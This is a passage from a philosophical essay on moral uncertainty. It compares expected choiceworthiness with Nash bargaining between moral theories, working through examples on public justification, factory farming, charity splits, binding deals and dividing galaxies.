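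| | First person's view | Second person's view |
|---|---|---|
| No law | −100 | −100 |
| Law 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Law 2 | 20 | −100 |
| Law 3 | −100 | 20 |

Only Law 1 is acceptable to both. MEC also selects it for someone with equal credence in the two views, since it scores 10 and the other laws score −40 or less. But if her credence in the first view is above about 0.92, MEC selects Law 2. The public justification principle still permits only Law 1, because one reasonable objector can block a law.

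Barrett and Schmidt find that the strict principle fails when the stakes are very high. Someone may think there is only a 5 per cent chance that factory farming is wrong, but more than 100 billion animals are killed each year, so the farms are still disastrous in expectation. Under MEC, the government should therefore restrict them even though some reasonable people reject the restrictions. The same problem arises for people in the far future and in other countries. Barrett and Schmidt therefore defend a weaker principle, under which a government should give public justification a lot of weight but can override it when enough is at stake. An objection counts for more if more people share it and if they think the law is worse.

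These results assume MEC, and Barrett and Schmidt leave bargaining approaches to later work. Bargaining could give very different results. If a restriction on factory farms is the only issue being negotiated, the Nash model gives it a 5 per cent chance, however many animals are involved. The exceptions that weaken the principle would then matter much less.

In Barrett and Schmidt's account, an objection matters partly because the objector might be right. Foreigners' objections therefore carry some weight, though less than those of the people who must obey the law. In a bargain, people who have nothing to offer and can't cause trouble carry no weight. L's adherents have no votes to trade when the majority bans their uses of the empty galaxies, but their reasonable objection still counts against the ban. If C's adherents disapprove of those uses only mildly, there is little to weigh against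 that objection. The principle gives less guidance about who should own the galaxies in the first place, because any property law must also be enforced and someone will object to each version.

Barrett and Schmidt also leave open how to turn the beliefs of a society into collective credences, and whose beliefs to include. It would be a mistake to set the credence in a claim equal to the proportion of people who accept it. Suppose there is an even chance that a moral claim is true, each of 100 people has a 60 per cent chance of judging it correctly, and 60 accept it while 40 reject it.

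- If they all judged independently, the odds in favour of the claim are 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1.
- If the 60 are repeating one teacher's opinion and the 40 are repeating another's, there are only two opinions, and they cancel out. The odds are even.

Neither result is a credence of 0.6. Forethought makes the related point that giving everyone in a group what they want can be very different from combining their best guesses about what is right. If the 100 people each control an equal share of some money, a bargain might split it 60–40, but if they judged independently and wanted only to find the right answer, they should act together on the claim.

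### Which arguments depend on people

Members of a group that gets less than its fair share can complain that someone has wronged them, but a theory cannot be wronged. Ignoring a true theory may wrong someone else, for example animals, if they matter on that theory. But that is a reason to weigh how bad the wrong would be, which MEC already does, not a reason to give each theory a fair share.

Some arguments for proportional shares apply only to groups, because people, unlike theories, may own what they have, have agreed to a division, or be prepared to fight if they get less. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead appeal to a case like the banker's, in which Jane is torn between a charity that supplies deworming pills and one that runs soup kitchens. They add that bargaining needs no common scale and resists fanaticism. They also point out that the proportional split is especially attractive in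 Jane's case because neither charity's work helps or hinders the other's and because, on both theories, her gift is a high-stakes decision compared with others she will face.

The second pair of reasons doesn't depend on fairness, but it doesn't single out proportional shares either, since many other divisions would also need no common scale and limit what a theory with tiny credence can claim. The problem of dividing up theories provides a better argument. Suppose each theory's starting share depends only on its credence, the shares always add up to the whole, and dividing a theory into versions never changes its total share. If a person has a credence of 0.1 in each of ten theories, each must get a tenth. If three of them turn out to be versions of one theory, that theory must get three tenths, so a credence of 0.3 gives a share of 30 per cent. The same reasoning covers any other credence.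 This shows which shares are right if theories should have shares at all. It gives no reason to prefer shares to MEC, which also gives the same answer however finely one divides the theories.

Many arguments for compromise between groups don't depend on moral uncertainty. A utilitarian with no moral doubts can treat disagreement as a fact about the world and ask, as Barrett and Schmidt put it, which laws do the most good given that not everyone is a utilitarian. Laws that many people reject tend to provoke resistance and be less stable. Trade can make both sides better off, and war usually wastes resources.

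These reasons are weakest when one group can impose its will while losing almost nothing. The majority then needs some other reason to leave room for a minority, such as respect for its members. Moral uncertainty is another, since the minority might be right. But only people who have doubts can act on that reason, and a powerful group may have no doubts.

### Learning after a deal

When someone learns something that bears on ethics, her credences change without anyone's consent, but when groups bargain, a good argument changes the outcome only if people with power accept it. Forethought doubts that most people would want their views thoroughly challenged. It points out that politicians pick advisers who broadly agree with them and ask how to put their own worldview into practice, not whether it is wrong. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same.

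A person can lose her advantage by treating a deal between her theories as binding. In Plant's case of the meat and the salad, the utilitarian representative gave up the meat in return for more charity work later. Suppose that before doing the work, the person becomes almost certain of the other theory, on which the duty to help others is fairly weak. That theory's representative would now prefer to drop the charity work. Lloyd's rule of recalculating deals at present credences lets the person drop it, but then the utilitarian representative has given up the meat for almost nothing.

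Breaking the deal would be a betrayal if the two parties were friends, but here nobody has been cheated, so her only reason to keep it is that a policy of keeping such deals might serve her better in the long run. That reason matters, because deals over time let bargaining take account of stakes when a single choice can't be divided.

Binding deals also have a less obvious drawback. When shares follow credences, both of the philanthropist's representatives welcome a fair test of their theories, because each expects its own share to rise. If a deal has fixed the shares permanently, neither expects to gain from the test, so both would refuse it even for a penny. The philanthropist would stop learning about ethics because learning could no longer change what she did. A deal in which later shares follow later credences avoids this, and both representatives should be happy to sign it, since each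 expects the evidence to favor its theory.

Groups bound by contract face a version of the same problem, and how serious it is depends on the contract's terms. Suppose C's adherents come to accept L after centuries of reflection. If the contract gave the Milky Way to them as people, they can use it as L recommends. If it permanently reserved the Milky Way for the kind of society that C favours, they can't, even if everyone alive by then agrees that C was a mistake. Such a permanent reservation would be much more dangerous if the contract were almost impossible to break.

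MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the future, because people can expect to learn much more. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In viatopia, existential risk is low, many moral views flourish and many futures are still open.

But a contract that is easy to revise protects the weaker side less. If groups' shares followed their numbers, each group would have an incentive to gain adherents through propaganda or by having more children, which isn't possible for moral theories within one person. Allowing changes only when every group consents would remove this incentive and still permit revisions based on lessons that everyone accepts. But it would also let any group that profits from an old mistake block its correction.

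### Gains for most views and gains for the correct view

A morally uncertain person may also have to judge a compromise that other people make. Forethought distinguishes how much most views gain from trade, how much the correct view gains, and how good the world is after trade according to the correct view. Only the last of these ultimately matters, but someone who doesn't know which view is correct should also care whether most views gain.

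In the bargain between M and L over a hybrid good, with the hybrid worth 0.9 on both views and a starting point of zero, the outcome achieved 9 per cent of L's ideal instead of 1 per cent, and still 99 per cent of M's. If L is correct, trade has multiplied the value of the world by nine but the result is still poor, whereas if M is correct, the result is excellent but trade has added nothing.

Counting the views that gain is only a rough guide, since she may think most of them are very unlikely. She would do better to weight each view by her credence in it, but she then needs a way to compare gains across views, and the method she chooses can reverse the verdict. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. Value has no limits on the first view, and both an upper and a lower limit on the second. The third has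 only an upper limit, so on that view very bad futures can be far worse than good ones are good.

| Future | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The person chooses between two plans. A safety-focused plan has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If a near-best future counts as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst, the essay's numbers give the following expected values. These values can be compared only within a row, and extinction is always worth 0.

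| What sets the common scale | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| All three views agree on the gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| All three agree on the gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The views agree in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

In the last row, the first and third views agree about how bad the worst future is, and the second and third agree about the gap between extinction and the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this approach plausible. They also find it plausible to normalise by variance, which makes the plans nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

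Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first two rows because of what they would imply if the universe turned out to be larger than expected. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of it we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who set her scale by the best feasible future would then have had to cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, since the view on which resources matter most shouldn't become irrelevant when we discover more of them. They conclude that unlimited views should have more influence than limited ones, at least in choices between futures better than extinction. They concede in a note that one could object using the argument about influence in small and vast universes.

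Bargaining between the three views needs no common scale, but as usual, the result depends on the starting point. If the starting point is extinction, the Nash solution is the safety-focused plan, because on the third view even a small chance of the upside-focused plan is worse than extinction. If the starting point is a lottery weighted by credence, no plan is better than the lottery on all three views. She should then take the upside-focused plan with a probability of one third, which risks the dystopia that is most important to avoid on the third view.

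### One compromise, two rankings

The galaxies example shows how two people with identical credences can disagree about a cosmic compromise. Both have a credence of 0.99 in C and 0.01 in L, and both think that all the resources are worth a million times as much on L as fully satisfying C is worth on C. One uses MEC, and the other uses the Nash formula with a starting point of zero. They compare four arrangements that C's and L's adherents might reach.

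| Arrangement | Value on C | Value on L | Expected choiceworthiness | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's adherents keep their thousandth, and L's uses get the rest | 1 | 0.999 | 9,991 | 1.00 |
| C's adherents keep half of their thousandth, and L's uses get the rest | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 9,995 | 0.50 |
| No deal: C's adherents keep 99 per cent, and L's uses get 1 per cent | 1 | 0.01 | 101 | 0.95 |
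| L's uses get everything | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |

A person who uses MEC ranks the arrangement in which C's adherents lose their utopia first and no deal last. A person who uses the Nash formula ranks the settlement first and prefers no deal to half a utopia. The two would rank the arrangements in the same order if everything were worth only as much on L as a full utopia is on C.

L's adherents might get the second arrangement by threatening C's adherents. Under MEC, that outcome is still better than a free trade that leaves C's utopia intact, unless one of her theories counts the threat against it. She would be pleased with a result that almost everyone in the civilisation had good reason to resent, and that she is 99 per cent sure is worse.

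### When other people already promote the theories she doubts

A morally uncertain person is rarely the only one acting on the theories she takes seriously. Suppose a donor with £100,000 gives equal credence to a theory that favours health charities and one that favours animal charities. Other people already give £9 million to health charities and £1 million to animal charities. If she wants total giving to match her credences as closely as possible, she should give all of her money to animal charities.

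The bargaining models don't support this. In the Nash model, other people's gifts add the same amount to every option and to the starting point, so they cancel out and she should still split her money equally. Those gifts don't matter under MEC either, as long as each extra pound does as much good as the last. But if the value of each cause grows with the square root of the money it receives, an extra pound for animals adds three times as much on its own theory's scale as an extra pound for health. With the scales aligned, she should then give everything to animals under MEC. The Nash model still recommends a nearly equal split, because a threefold difference in what a pound achieves works like a change of units, which doesn't affect the Nash solution.

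So the clearest reason to take account of other donors is diminishing returns. As Plant observes, that is a reason to diversify even for someone with a single moral theory. It also applies to someone who is morally uncertain.

Whether other people can hedge for her also depends on the theory. If she wants to help animals in case they matter, someone else's donation may do that just as well as hers. But if she worries that lying is wrong, someone else's honesty doesn't excuse her lies. She also shouldn't count other people's support twice. If many thoughtful people accept a theory she doubts, that may be a reason to raise her credence in it, but once she has, their numbers give her no further reason to promote it.

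Satiable views are the simplest case. Suppose C's adherents have secured the Milky Way and she owns a distant galaxy. Nothing she does with her galaxy matters according to C, so she should devote it to L's uses even if she is 99 per cent sure of C. If the majority held the linear view M instead, their 99 per cent of the resources would not satisfy M, and her galaxy would matter as much as any other according to M.
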